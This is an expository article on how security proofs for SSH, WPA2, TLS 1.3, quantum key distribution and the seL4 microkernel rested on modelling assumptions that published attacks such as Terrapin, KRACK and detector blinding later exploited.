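OpenSSH began to prefer counter mode in version 5.2, but old versions stayed in use. *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* (2016) reports an internet scan that found 130,980 OpenSSH servers still vulnerable to the 2009 attack, and about 20,000 more vulnerable to a new attack that bypasses the countermeasures in version 5.2.

### Terrapin

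The developers of OpenSSH had meanwhile added new kinds of encryption. In Encrypt-then-MAC, added in 2012, the sender leaves the packet length unencrypted and computes the tag from the ciphertext, so the receiver can check the tag before decrypting anything. ChaCha20-Poly1305, added in 2013, still encrypts the length, but with a separate key. *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* gives security proofs for both, based on detailed descriptions of the algorithms as OpenSSH implements them.

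In 2023 Bäumer and colleagues broke the integrity of both with an attack they called Terrapin. It starts before encryption, while the client and server are exchanging unencrypted messages to agree on keys. The server signs a summary of this exchange, but the summary covers only certain messages. It leaves out IGNORE messages, which either side may send at any time and the other side must disregard. An attacker who controls the network can therefore insert an IGNORE message without affecting the signature. The client still counts this message in its sequence numbers, which SSH does not reset when encryption begins.

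| Message from the server | Number at the server | Number at the client |
|---|---|---|
| List of algorithms | 0 | 0 |
| Key exchange and signature | 1 | 1 |
| IGNORE, inserted by the attacker | – | 2 |
| "Use the new keys from now on" | 2 | 3 |
| First encrypted packet, deleted by the attacker | 3 | – |
| Second encrypted packet | 4 | 4 |

The client's count is one too high until the attacker deletes the first encrypted packet, which makes the two counts agree again. Every later tag is then correct, so neither side detects the deletion.

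The attacker learns no keys and reads no messages, but the missing packet may be the one in which the server lists its optional features. Deleting it can switch off OpenSSH's protection against eavesdroppers who study keystroke timing. In AsyncSSH, a library with further bugs, Bäumer and colleagues could log a victim into an account the attacker controlled. Their scan found that 71.6% of SSH servers supported an affected kind of encryption and 63.2% preferred one.

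The published proofs assumed that both counters are zero when encryption begins. Readers of the 2016 paper could hardly have noticed this, because the relevant pseudocode appeared only in a separate work by Hansen, one of the paper's authors. Bäumer and colleagues found the same assumption in the work of Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre. They also describe an analysis of SSH by Cadé and Blanchet that came close to exposing the problem. The proof tool could not store a changing counter, so the model let the attacker choose the sequence numbers. Terrapin needs this ability, but Cadé and Blanchet were proving that the session key stays secret and did not examine whether packets could go missing.

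The older formats resisted Terrapin, though nobody had designed them to. With CBC or counter mode and a tag computed on the unencrypted packet, deleting a packet makes the next one decrypt incorrectly, so its tag check fails. ChaCha20-Poly1305 decrypts each packet using only the key and the sequence number, so a deletion disrupts no other decryption state. With Encrypt-then-MAC, the tag check passes but the next packet usually decrypts to nonsense, which limits what an attacker can do.

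Schwenk, Bäumer and Brinkmann (2026), in *Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH*, examined whether SSH encryption that is unaffected by Terrapin is also secure. In their model, the attacker may set the sequence numbers at both ends before the first encrypted packet, and wins if the receiver accepts a forged or misplaced message. They compared eight kinds of SSH encryption against three attackers: one sees only ciphertexts, one also knows the messages, and one chooses the messages. Four kinds fail against the weakest attacker. Only AES-GCM, which keeps its own packet counter, withstands all three. Its proof assumes that this counter is independent of the sequence number, and an implementation that calculated one from the other would be vulnerable to Terrapin.

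Some of the failures are theoretical. The new attack on CBC with chosen messages succeeds with probability 2⁻⁷², far too rarely to be useful. The model also leaves out how the application handles a nonsensical packet, so some attacks that succeed in the model would fail in practice.

### The Wi-Fi handshake and its proof

WPA2 is the security protocol that protected most Wi-Fi networks in 2017. A device and an access point begin with a shared secret, which on a home network comes from the password. They use the four-way handshake to turn it into a fresh session key:

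1. The access point sends a random number.
2. The device picks a random number of its own, computes the session key from the shared secret and both numbers, and sends its number with an authentication tag.
3. The access point computes the same key and sends a confirmation, also with a tag.
4. The device acknowledges the confirmation and installs the key, which means that it begins to encrypt data with it.

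For each data packet, the device then combines the session key with a nonce, a number it must use only once with that key. The nonces start at a fixed value and count upwards.

*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proved this protocol correct in a formal logic, with a separate proof for each part. According to *Proving IEEE 802.11i Secure* (Sundararajan, 2008), the properties include that only authorised devices can join the network and that the keys are fresh and secret. According to the 2005 paper, the proof also holds for various strategies for recovering from failures.

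Other researchers had proved the encryption of the data packets secure. In *KRACKing WPA2 by Forcing Nonce Reuse* (2017), Vanhoef recalls being asked at his doctoral defence in 2016 whether WPA2 was really safe. It seemed safe to him, with "No attacks in 14 years & proven secure".

### KRACK

A year later, *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) showed how to break the handshake. Radio messages often get lost, so the access point resends the third message if it receives no acknowledgement. An attacker positioned between the device and the access point blocks the acknowledgement. By then the device has installed the key and may have sent some data. When the third message arrives again, the device reinstalls the same key and resets the nonce to its starting value.

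Its next packets therefore use nonces that it has already used with that key. Encryption in WPA2 usually works by computing a keystream k from the key and the nonce and sending m ⊕ k. If the device encrypts two messages m₁ and m₂ with the same keystream, an eavesdropper can calculate

(m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂.

Much network traffic is predictable, and an attacker who knows m₁ can work out m₂. According to the white paper version of *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, an attacker can decrypt packets, and so hijack connections, if the network uses CCMP, which is based on AES. If the network uses TKIP or GCMP, the attacker can also forge packets.

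All the proved properties still hold during this attack. The attacker never learns the session key, and the device and access point have correctly identified each other. In his slides for the conference paper, Vanhoef (2017) lists the two earlier results as a proof that the negotiated key is secret and a proof that the encryption protocol is secure. The encryption proof assumes that no nonce repeats under the same key. The handshake proof could have justified this assumption, but its model left out key installation, so it could not show that a device installs each key only once.

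A simple fix is for a device to refuse to reinstall a key it is already using. In 2020 Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger published a machine-checked analysis of the patched protocol. Their model includes key installation, nonces and several other features of WPA2, and it was the first detailed enough to reveal KRACK.

### Does the cycle converge?

SSH and WPA2 went through the same cycle, in which researchers prove a theorem, somebody finds an attack outside the model, and researchers enlarge the model and prove a new theorem. Sometimes the protocol changes to fit the model instead. After Terrapin, OpenSSH proposed a stricter key exchange that resets the sequence numbers, and 28 vendors had published patches implementing it by February 2024.

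If a protocol stayed the same, successive proofs might eventually leave nothing out. The packet length, the counters and the repeated third message were all in the public standards, so a sufficiently patient modeller could have included them. But SSH changed after the 2009 attack. Partly in response to it, developers introduced the encryption methods that Terrapin breaks, and these had a weakness that the original format did not.

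A newer model can describe one aspect of a protocol in more detail and still leave out others that earlier models covered. Schwenk and colleagues examine only integrity, because they wanted a clear verdict on Terrapin. Their classification therefore lists the CBC format as secure against attackers who know but cannot choose the messages, even though Albrecht, Paterson and Watson extracted 32 bits from it. Schwenk and colleagues state this limitation openly, but a reader who saw only the word "secure" could be misled.

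TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic, is the most encouraging case. Researchers analysed its drafts before the IETF published the final version in 2018. In 2015 Fournet, writing for a research project on verified TLS software, told the working group that one draft let an attacker delete packets from the beginning of a connection by manipulating the sequence numbers. Terrapin, published eight years later, is essentially the same attack on SSH. Fournet expected that the attack on TLS would probably make the handshake fail, but the working group still went back to resetting the numbers to zero with each new key. TLS also checks the complete handshake, and Bäumer and colleagues know of no attack of this kind on the final version. The working group could fix the problem by editing the draft, whereas Bäumer and colleagues had to contact 33 vendors about SSH.

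Even so, Drucker and Gueron found a gap in the proofs of TLS 1.3 within a year of its publication. Two computers can authenticate each other with a previously agreed secret key instead of certificates. Suppose Alice and Bob share such a key, and both open and accept connections. When Alice opens a connection to Bob, an attacker can send her messages back to her. Her own server software holds the right key, so every check succeeds and she mistakes her own server for Bob's. Drucker and Gueron called this the Selfie attack and demonstrated it on OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library.

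The attacker cannot read anything, but the consequences may still be serious. If Alice was sending Bob a backup of her files, both copies are now on her machine, though she thinks Bob has one. The proofs had assumed that exactly one client and one server know each key and that they never swap roles. Drucker and Gueron extended the model to cover the missing case, and users can avoid the attack by keeping the roles fixed. Unlike the counters in SSH, this assumption concerns how people set up their computers, so protocol designers can only ask them to follow it.

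## Quantum key distribution: "unconditional security" and blinded detectors

The encryption in SSH, Wi-Fi and TLS would fail if somebody found a fast enough way to solve the mathematical problems behind it. Physicists designed quantum key distribution (QKD) to remove this risk. Two parties, Alice and Bob, agree on a secret key by sending single photons, and the security proofs rely on quantum mechanics instead of on a mathematical problem being hard to solve. Some of the first proofs, by Mayers and by Lo and Chau, have "unconditional security" in their titles. The attacks described below exploit Bob's light detectors, which turned out not to behave as the proofs assume, so the attacks do not contradict the proofs.

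### How BB84 works

Bennett and Brassard proposed the best-known protocol, BB84, in 1984. Alice can encode a bit in a photon's polarisation in two ways, or bases. In the upright basis, horizontal means 0 and vertical means 1. In the diagonal basis, +45° means 0 and −45° means 1. Measuring a photon in the basis Alice used gives her bit, while measuring it in the other basis gives a random bit and destroys the original polarisation.

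In outline, the protocol has six steps:

1. Alice picks random bits and a random basis for each, and sends one photon per bit.
2. Bob measures each photon in a basis that he picks at random.
3. Once Bob has the photons, Alice publicly announces her bases. They discard the bits for which Bob used the other basis, about half of them. This is sifting.
4. For error estimation, they publicly compare a random half of the remaining bits and stop if too many differ.
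5. Alice publishes information that lets Bob correct the errors in the bits they did not compare.
6. In privacy amplification, they condense these bits into a shorter key. If an eavesdropper, Eve, knows one of two bits, for example, she still knows nothing about their "exclusive or".

Suppose Eve measures every photon and sends Bob a replacement that matches her result. She picks the wrong basis half the time, and Bob's bit is then random, so a quarter of the sifted bits will be wrong. If Alice and Bob compare 100 bits, Eve escapes notice with probability (3/4)¹⁰⁰, or about three in ten trillion.

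### What the proofs show

Eve could try a cleverer attack, such as storing the photons and measuring them together after hearing the public discussion. According to *Security of Quantum Key Distribution*, a thesis on these proofs, it took more than a decade until Mayers proved BB84 secure against arbitrary attacks in 1996. Lo and Chau published a simpler proof in 1999, but for a protocol in which Alice and Bob need quantum computers. Shor and Preskill then removed the need for quantum computers in *Simple Proof of Security of the BB84 Quantum Key Distribution Protocol*.

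Their argument begins with an imaginary protocol in which Alice creates pairs of entangled photons and sends Bob one from each pair. If a pair is perfect, Alice and Bob get the same random bit when they measure in the same basis, and nothing Eve holds can be correlated with it. Eve's interference causes errors in one basis or the other. Alice and Bob can estimate both error rates from a random sample, because Eve doesn't know which photons are in the sample while she has access to them. If the rates are low enough, a quantum error-correcting code turns the remaining pairs into a smaller number of almost perfect ones.

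Shor and Preskill then show that Alice can measure her photons before she sends Bob his without changing the outcome. Bob can also skip half of the error correction, because it does not affect the values of his bits. The simplified protocol is exactly BB84, so any attack on BB84 would also work on the imaginary protocol.

If a fraction δ of the compared bits are wrong, Alice and Bob can turn roughly a fraction

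1 − 2H(δ), where H(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ),

of the uncompared bits into a secret key. One H(δ) is the cost of correcting Bob's errors, and the other is the cost of removing whatever Eve may know. With 5% errors they keep about 43% of the bits. At 11% they keep nothing, so they must stop if the error rate is that high. They have to attribute every error to Eve, even though most errors in practice come from imperfect equipment.

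"Unconditional" means that the theorem sets no limit on Eve's computing power and lets her do anything to the photons that quantum mechanics permits. The theorem still has conditions. Shor and Preskill point out that their proof needs a source of perfect single photons, while most experimental systems used weak laser pulses. Such a pulse sometimes contains two photons, and Eve could keep one and measure it after Alice announces her bases. Researchers later closed this gap with decoy states, pulses of deliberately varied brightness that expose such selective tampering.

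The security agencies of France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden identify two further conditions in their *Position Paper on Quantum Key Distribution* (2024). First, Alice and Bob must authenticate their public discussion, or Eve can impersonate each to the other. This requires a secret they already share or a conventional digital signature. Second, encryption that resists unlimited computing power needs a key as long as the message. QKD is usually far too slow to supply one, so users feed its keys into an ordinary cipher such as AES, which brings back a computational assumption.

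### Turning detectors into light meters

In *Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination* (2010), Lydersen, Wiechers and colleagues attacked the detectors of two commercial systems, ID Quantique's Clavis2 and MagiQ Technologies' QPN 5505. Both systems detect photons with avalanche photodiodes. When the voltage across such a diode is above a certain level, a single photon sets off an avalanche of current. The electronics register a "click" when the current crosses a threshold.

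A steady bright light makes current flow through a resistor in the diode's power supply, which lowers the voltage across the diode. The avalanches stop, and the detector is blind to single photons. Its current is then proportional to the brightness of the light, but the electronics still report a click whenever the current crosses the threshold. Eve can therefore make a detector click by adding a bright enough pulse.

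Eve measures Alice's photons as before and sends Bob bright pulses instead of single photons. If Bob uses the same basis as Eve, the whole pulse reaches one detector, which clicks. If he uses the other basis, the pulse splits evenly between his two detectors, and neither half is bright enough to cause a click.

| Eve's basis | Bob's result with normal detectors | Bob's result with blinded detectors |
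|---|---|---|
| Same as Bob's | Eve's bit | Eve's bit |
| Different from Bob's | Random bit | No click |

Eve's wrong guesses would normally cause errors, but here they cause missing clicks. Bob expects many missing clicks, because most photons get lost in the fibre or fail to register. Whenever Bob gets a click, he and Eve have used the same basis and have the same bit. Eve then listens to the public discussion and performs the same corrections and privacy amplification as Bob, which gives her the same key.

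For perfect control, a pulse that always triggers the right detector at full power must never trigger a detector at half power. In Clavis2, 932 microwatts always triggered either detector, and 647 microwatts or less never triggered any. Half of 932 is 466, well below 647, so Eve has a comfortable margin. Removing the resistor does not prevent blinding in Clavis2, because brighter light still blinds the diode by heating it.

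Lydersen and colleagues showed that they could control the detectors and designed an eavesdropping device that used off-the-shelf parts, but they did not build one for either product. They considered building one unnecessary because a team that included two of them, Makarov and Skaar, had already tested a complete eavesdropper on a research system.

### Copying a whole key

Gerhardt, Liu and colleagues (2010) describe that test in *Full-field implementation of a perfect eavesdropper on a quantum cryptography system*. The system linked buildings at the National University of Singapore through 290 metres of fibre and used a variant of BB84 with entangled photons. The researchers inserted Eve's equipment halfway along the fibre. In a five-minute trial, it sent Bob about 8.7 million bright pulses. Of these, 99.75% caused a click, none in the wrong detector.

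The error rate stayed between 5% and 6%, which was normal for this system, and the key rate did not change noticeably. In one session Eve obtained all 393,323 bits of Bob's sifted key, from which Alice and Bob computed a final key of 218,462 bits. Her equipment delayed the signal by 212 nanoseconds, but Alice and Bob set their clocks by the arriving photons, so they could not detect a constant delay.

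Gerhardt and colleagues knew the system thoroughly and adjusted Eve's equipment to Bob's detectors beforehand, but they argue that a real attacker could make these adjustments unobtrusively. Their experiment shows that error estimation, the step that should expose Eve, can give a normal result while she copies the entire key.

### Patching the detectors or removing them

ID Quantique introduced countermeasures after Lydersen and colleagues warned it. MagiQ replied that it had discontinued the QPN 5505. An obvious patch is a power meter at Bob's entrance that raises an alarm when it detects bright light. Lydersen and colleagues thought this adequate against blinding but wanted the meter included in a security proof. They also warned that a detector switching between its two modes may respond to much fainter pulses, which a meter could miss.

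Eve can also blind other types of detector. In continuous-variable QKD, Bob measures light waves with ordinary photodiodes, and Eve's interference shows up as excess noise. *Experimental demonstration of a coherent detector blinding attack* (2026) reports an attack on a complete receiver of this type. The receiver's electronics ignored constant light, so the simplest form of blinding failed, but rapidly varying light worked. The researchers added noise to imitate a strong eavesdropping attack and showed that blinding could hide it. They didn't extract a key. They also identified countermeasures that need no new components.

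A more thorough solution is to stop trusting the detectors. In 2012 Lo, Curty and Qi proposed measurement-device-independent QKD, in which Alice and Bob each send photons to a relay between them. The relay measures a photon from each together and announces a result that reveals how Alice's and Bob's bits are related, but not what the bits are. Alice and Bob then compare a sample of their bits, as in BB84. A dishonest relay would cause errors in that sample, so even Eve can operate the relay.

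Alice and Bob must still trust their own light sources. *From Fundamental Dynamics to Applied Cryptography* (2026), a thesis on QKD, warns that the modulators that set each photon's state can leak information and develops a version without active modulators.

### Security from a Bell test

Device-independent QKD removes trust in the inner workings of the sources as well. Alice and Bob treat their devices as black boxes. In each round, each of them picks a setting, 1 or 2, and the device answers +1 or −1. Write A₁ and A₂ for the answers of Alice's device, and B₁ and B₂ for Bob's. Over many rounds they estimate the average of

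S = A₁B₁ + A₁B₂ + A₂B₁ − A₂B₂ = A₁(B₁ + B₂) + A₂(B₁ − B₂).

If the devices' answers are all fixed in advance, one of the two brackets is 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so the average of S cannot exceed 2. This limit is a Bell inequality. Entangled particles can reach 2√2, about 2.83. A result well above 2 shows that the answers were not all fixed in advance, and it limits how much Eve can know about them, whoever built the devices.

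Eve controls the output of blinded detectors, so they should fail this test. But if Alice and Bob ignore rounds without a click, she can fake a high S by preventing clicks in unfavourable rounds, much as she hides her wrong guesses in BB84. They must therefore count every round, which requires very efficient detectors. *Long-range photonic device-independent quantum key distribution using SPDC sources and linear optics* (2025) finds that systems using only photons need about 90% efficiency for a practical key rate. Detectors in commercial systems rarely reached 50% in 2010, according to Lydersen and colleagues.

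In 2022, three groups published experimental demonstrations of device-independent QKD. As Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Device-independent quantum key distribution over 100 km with single atoms*, only one, which used trapped ions and 3.5 metres of fibre, achieved security with a finite number of rounds. The other two, with single atoms and with entangled photons, covered up to several hundred metres but showed only a positive asymptotic rate, meaning that the devices were good enough to produce a key if they ran indefinitely.

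Lu and colleagues entangled two single atoms through 11 kilometres of fibre. In 624 hours they collected about 1.2 million entangled pairs, measured S = 2.61, and estimated that they could extract 135,300 secret bits. At that rate, 0.06 bits per second, a 256-bit AES key takes over an hour. The guarantee has a failure probability of up to 1 in 100,000, though the key rate stays positive under far stricter limits. At 100 kilometres they report only an asymptotic rate.

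Even this form of QKD needs several assumptions:

- Quantum mechanics is correct.
- Alice and Bob choose their settings randomly, and Eve cannot predict them.
- Their public discussion is authenticated, and the ordinary computers that process the key work correctly.
- No information about settings or answers leaks out of their laboratories.

Meeting the last assumption takes engineering. Reading an atom makes it glow, and this light could escape through the fibre and reveal the answer. Lu and colleagues installed filters that let through less than a ten-millionth of it. Their two atoms and the relay were in the same laboratory, with the fibre on spools, and the measurements were slow enough for a signal to pass between the devices. The team therefore had to assume that the devices did not use such a signal to coordinate their answers.

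### What security agencies recommend

The US National Security Agency, in *Post-Quantum Cybersecurity Resources*, rejects vendors' claims that the laws of physics guarantee the security of QKD. It argues that security depends heavily on the implementation, and that hardware is very hard to validate to the tiny error tolerances cryptography demands. It does not expect to approve QKD products for national security systems unless these and other limitations are overcome. In FedTech's *A Guide to Quantum Key Distribution for the Federal Government* (2026), a US defence official says her department does not currently allow QKD for distributing keys. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Quantum networking technologies* (August 2025), also refuses to support QKD for government or military use.

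All of these agencies prefer post-quantum cryptography, such as the Kyber scheme discussed earlier. Kyber's security rests on unproved mathematical assumptions, and its software has had timing leaks. But it runs on ordinary computers, and its maintainers could fix those leaks with a software update. The agencies evidently consider an openly tested mathematical assumption a smaller risk than special hardware that few people can examine. The four European agencies add that some vendors sold a QKD protocol that lacked a sufficient security proof and later turned out to be insecure.

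Supporters of QKD reply that users can combine the two. The Quantum Communications Hub's *Community Response to the NCSC 2020 Quantum Security Technologies White Paper* (2020) calls the choice between them a false dichotomy. QKD also has an advantage against attackers who record encrypted traffic now and hope to decrypt it decades later, because Eve can blind the detectors only while Alice and Bob are creating the key.

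Few people use QKD so far. The *Quantum key distribution research report* (2026), which Technopolis wrote for the British government's DSIT based on 38 interviews, found only research, testbeds and pilot projects. The interviewees, about two-thirds of whom were QKD suppliers or academics, regarded the gap between real systems and the proofs as a sign of immaturity, not a fundamental flaw.

Certification of QKD systems has begun. In 2024 Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, certified a protection profile, which lists security requirements for a class of QKD devices. Each product still needs its own certificate. In February 2026 SMARTS-Quanttelecom announced that Russia's FSB security service had certified its Kvalion 1.0 system to protect information other than state secrets, according to CNews' *«СМАРТС-Кванттелеком» получила сертификаты ФСБ России на квантовую криптографическую систему «КВАЛИОН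 1.0»* (2026).

Certificates also rest on assumptions. The German profile belongs to the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. Mariia Bakhtina, a researcher at Masaryk University, explains in Help Net Security's *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (2026) that a certificate under this scheme covers only a fixed configuration and the vendor's written security claims. Her team found a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that the network interface was trusted, so the evaluators had probably never tested that interface.

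## seL4: stated assumptions and the bugs found in them

The developers of seL4 publish its assumptions on a web page in fairly plain language, whereas buyers of that camera would have had to infer its assumptions from the vendor's security claims. The developers also publish notes on the security bugs they fix, so readers can check whether the bugs occurred in the areas those assumptions cover.

### What the kernel does and what the proofs show

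An operating-system kernel has full control of the hardware and decides what every other program may do, so a bug in it can defeat all the computer's other protections. Most kernels, such as Linux's, also contain device drivers, file systems and network software. A microkernel such as seL4 leaves these jobs to ordinary programs. It mainly keeps programs apart and lets them communicate. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, says the difference in code size is three orders of magnitude. seL4 has about 12,000 lines of C and a little assembly code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the UNSW Sydney group that created it. A small kernel can still have serious bugs. Heiser mentions critical vulnerabilities in three commercial microkernel-based systems, QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx.

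Programs on seL4 can do only what their capabilities allow. A capability is a token that a program cannot forge. It refers to an object, such as a block of memory, and to the operations its holder may perform on that object. The main theorems about seL4 are:

- The C code behaves only as its specification allows. This is functional correctness, and it rules out crashes, buffer overflows and similar errors in the code it covers, because the specification permits none of them.
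- A program cannot change data without authorisation. This property is called integrity.
- A program cannot learn data without authorisation. This is confidentiality.
- The machine code does what the C code does, so users need not trust the compiler. This is binary correctness.

The seL4 project proved functional correctness first. In Isabelle, the project's proof assistant, "sorry" marks a step that is assumed but not yet proved. The developers removed the last "sorry" on 29 July 2009, and the project celebrates the date every year.

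Confidentiality is the hardest of these properties to state, because it compares two runs of the machine. Take two states s and t, and write s ≈ t if they differ only in data that a given program is not allowed to read. Leaving out many details, the theorem is that

*if s ≈ t, and one step takes s to s′ and t to t′, then s′ ≈ t′.*

If the two runs look the same to the program at the start, they look the same to it after any number of steps, so the program cannot work out the forbidden data. This guarantee depends on what counts as part of a state.

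### Which builds have proofs

seL4 can be compiled for many processors and with many options, but the proofs apply only to certain combinations, called verified configurations. The number of verified configurations grew in 2026. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the verification work, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors that year. It had already proved functional correctness and integrity for those processors.

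Proofcraft also proved functional correctness for seL4's MCS configuration on 64-bit RISC-V, an open processor architecture. MCS supports mixed-criticality systems, in which, for example, a car's safety functions share a processor with less important software. It changes large parts of the kernel, so the older proofs did not carry over. The MCS proof for 64-bit Arm is under way.

Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists binary correctness proofs only for 32-bit ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V, so the compiler remains part of the trusted computing base on 64-bit Arm.

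All these proofs cover a kernel running on a single processor core. When several cores run kernel code at once, each can change data that another is using, so a proof must cover every possible interleaving of their steps. Users can avoid the problem by running a separate copy of seL4 on each core. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes a new way for such copies to signal each other on Arm.

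Since that release, every Arm platform that seL4 supports has had a verified configuration, but users can easily build a different one by accident. Until July 2026, the default settings for some Arm builds differed from those in the proofs, so somebody who compiled seL4 without changing anything could get a kernel that the proofs did not cover. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) announced new defaults for two options to match the proofs.

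### The list of assumptions

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists seven assumptions, two of which concern the kernel's own assembly and boot code. The assembly, about 340 lines on Arm and a similar number on other architectures, mainly handles kernel entry and exit and direct hardware access. The boot code, about 1,200 lines, loads the kernel and sets up the initial state from which the proofs start. The developers proved an earlier version of the boot code correct down to an executable specification, but the current proofs assume that it sets up the initial state correctly.

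The hardware management assumption covers caches and the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). A cache holds copies of recently used data close to the processor. The TLB does the same for address translations, which map a program's addresses to locations in physical memory. The kernel has to clear or update these copies at the right moments. The proofs assume that it does so correctly and that these operations never affect the kernel's own behaviour. The Foundation adds that the second assumption holds if the kernel uses the operations correctly.

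Virtual memory, the system of address translations that keeps programs apart, is a less clear-cut case. The proofs fully cover how seL4 manages translations for other programs. But the kernel's own memory accesses are also translated, and a mistake there could make the kernel read or write the wrong place. The model treats the kernel's memory as well-behaved, which the developers justify by proving certain conditions about the kernel. The proof assistant checks these proofs, but it cannot check whether the developers have thought of every condition they need, so they ask readers to trust them on that.

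Some devices, such as network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor, which is called direct memory access (DMA). The translations that restrict programs do not restrict DMA, so a faulty driver could make a network card overwrite the kernel with the next packet. The proofs assume that no such device is present or that all of them work correctly. In practice, somebody must verify the drivers of all DMA devices. These drivers run as ordinary programs, so a reader who knows only that seL4 isolates ordinary programs could easily overlook this requirement.

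The hardware must work as the model predicts, must not be tampered with, and must run within its operating conditions. The Foundation gives the example of a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory, and concludes that "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world".

The last assumption is that the model includes every channel through which information can flow. The developers know this is false. This affects only the confidentiality theorem, which is limited to the channels in the model. Those include all storage in the kernel but no timing channels.

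The Foundation separately mentions that the proof also assumes the underlying logic is consistent and the proof checker has checked this proof correctly. It considers both assumptions very likely to be true and advises anyone worried about the proof to focus on the seven listed assumptions instead.

The seL4 developers do not regard the assumptions as a weakness, because people have to trust only a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines of code. The developers have reviewed those pieces thoroughly by hand, and they think most of them could be verified in principle, since other research groups have verified assembly code and low-level hardware management. The obstacle is combining all the results in one framework.

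### Where the bugs were

Release notes for seL4 mark the changes that matter for security. Those for 14.0.0 and 16.0.0, together with the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024), describe seven such bugs:

| Fixed in | Bug | Severity | Why the proofs did not exclude it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.0.0 | Crash when a virtual processor receives an interrupt, on multicore Arm | Critical | Unverified configuration |
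| 13.0.0 | Crash when a program discards cached data from a page it may not write to, on 64-bit Arm | Critical | Unverified configuration |
| 13.0.0 | Erased memory still readable by going around the cache, on some Arm platforms | Medium | Caches are absent from the model |
| 14.0.0 | Crash caused by wrong records of virtual processors, on x86 | Critical | Unverified configuration |
| 16.0.0 | Crash during cache maintenance, on 32-bit Arm | Critical | Cache maintenance is an assumption |
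| 16.0.0 | Virtual machine can run its own code inside the kernel, on 64-bit x86 | Critical | Unverified configuration |
| 16.0.0 | One guest system can overwrite another's register, on Arm | Medium | Context switching is an assumption |

The two bugs marked as assumptions in release 16.0.0 also affected verified configurations. To trigger the crash, a program mapped a block of memory through a page table, removed the page table, and then asked the kernel to perform cache maintenance on the block, for example to write cached data back to memory. The block no longer had an address, but the program's capability still contained the old one, and the kernel used it without checking whether anything was still mapped there. The processor raised an error while running kernel code, and the whole system crashed.

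In the model, cache maintenance has no effect on the kernel, so it cannot fail. This is reasonable for a valid address. But the real instruction requires the address to be mapped, and the model left out this precondition. The developers could therefore complete the proof without showing that the kernel met it.

This bug is hard to place on either side of the verification boundary. The cache and the processor worked as designed, but the kernel failed to make a check before using them. A more accurate model of the instruction would have exposed the missing check when the developers tried to prove the kernel correct. The bug was in all previous versions, so manual review had also missed it. An earlier hint was the very similar crash on 64-bit Arm in release 13.0.0, where the kernel also issued a cache instruction that the processor rejected. The notes correctly stated that 32-bit Arm did not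 have that earlier bug.

The third cache bug made the specification itself untrue in a sense. Suppose a memory cell contains 7, part of somebody's password, and the kernel erases it before giving the memory to another program. The new value, 0, first goes into the cache, while main memory still contains 7. The kernel then has to push the 0 out to main memory, but on some Arm platforms the kernel pushed it only part of the way. Normal reads of the cell returned 0, but a program that bypassed the cache still got 7. In the model, there is only one memory and the cell contains 0. The Foundation notes that the bug breaks functional correctness in the sense that a cleared block may not yet look cleared. It considers the bug unlikely to be exploitable, because systems with strict security boundaries do not reuse memory across them.

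The register bug involves two guest operating systems, each running in a virtual machine on the same processor. When the kernel switches between them, it must save the first guest's registers and load the second's. It omitted PAR_EL1, the register in which the processor stores the result of a guest's request to translate an address. If the switch came after a guest wrote the register but before it read the value back, the guest could find another guest's value there. The damage was limited, and ordinary programs were unaffected. Still, one program could change another's data without authorisation, which integrity is meant to exclude. The Foundation's list of seven has no entry for context switching. Presumably it falls under assembly code and direct hardware accesses, but few readers of the list would have guessed that these included the choice of which registers to save.

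The most serious of the seven bugs was in a configuration that no proof covered, so it did not depend on a false assumption. A malicious virtual machine monitor (the program that manages a guest) and a malicious guest, working together, could make the kernel jump to an address of their choice when the guest failed to start. They could then run any code with full control of the machine. The bug affected versions 13.0.0 to 15.0.0 in builds that support 64-bit guests on x86, a feature introduced in 13.0.0. The older x86 crash affected every version from 4.0.0 to 13.0.0. The Foundation describes the configuration with the multicore crash as unverified and not thoroughly tested but "generally assumed to be working".

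Most of the attacks require capabilities that a careful designer would not grant. Two common frameworks for building systems on seL4, Microkit and CAmkES, generally do not give components the capabilities needed to cause the cache crashes. The risk is greater in dynamic systems, where some programs create and remove others at run time.

The Foundation attributes all seven bugs to unverified configurations or to areas covered by the proofs' assumptions. This agrees with its advice to worry about the list of assumptions, but the classification is the project's own and covers only three releases. Three of the seven bugs involve caches, which suggests that the assumption about hardware management deserves more suspicion than its one paragraph on the list implies. The other four are in code for virtual machines, most of it in configurations that somebody chose for their features even though no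 proof covered them.

### Bugs that turned up during the proofs

Extending the proofs to new configurations can also reveal bugs. According to the 16.0.0 release notes, the MCS proofs uncovered several of the problems fixed in that release.

One bug from release 14.0.0 shows how this happens. To save time, seL4 delays storing a guest's state when it switches to an ordinary program. If that program was the guest's monitor and it set the guest's timer to a new value, the kernel could overwrite the new value with the old one when it switched back to the guest. Ryan Barry found the bug while working on the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm, and Alison Felizzi found it independently.

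A test would have revealed the bug only if it performed this sequence of switches and then checked the timer, whereas Barry's proof had to cover every sequence. Proving other properties besides functional correctness can also expose mistakes that the specification shares with the code. The code still refines such a specification, but an attempt to prove integrity may fail.

### The audit of 2026

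After 16.0.0, the developers turned to the code without proofs. Release 17.0.0, in autumn 2026, fixed problems in unverified configurations and followed an audit of the parts of verified configurations that the proofs don't cover. The Foundation again recommended upgrading for security reasons, and it thanked the AI company Anthropic for constructively reporting some of the problems.

The announcement does not mention how Anthropic found them, but the company has a large programme that uses its Claude models to find bugs in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, it had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, who had fixed 629 of them (Anthropic, 2026).

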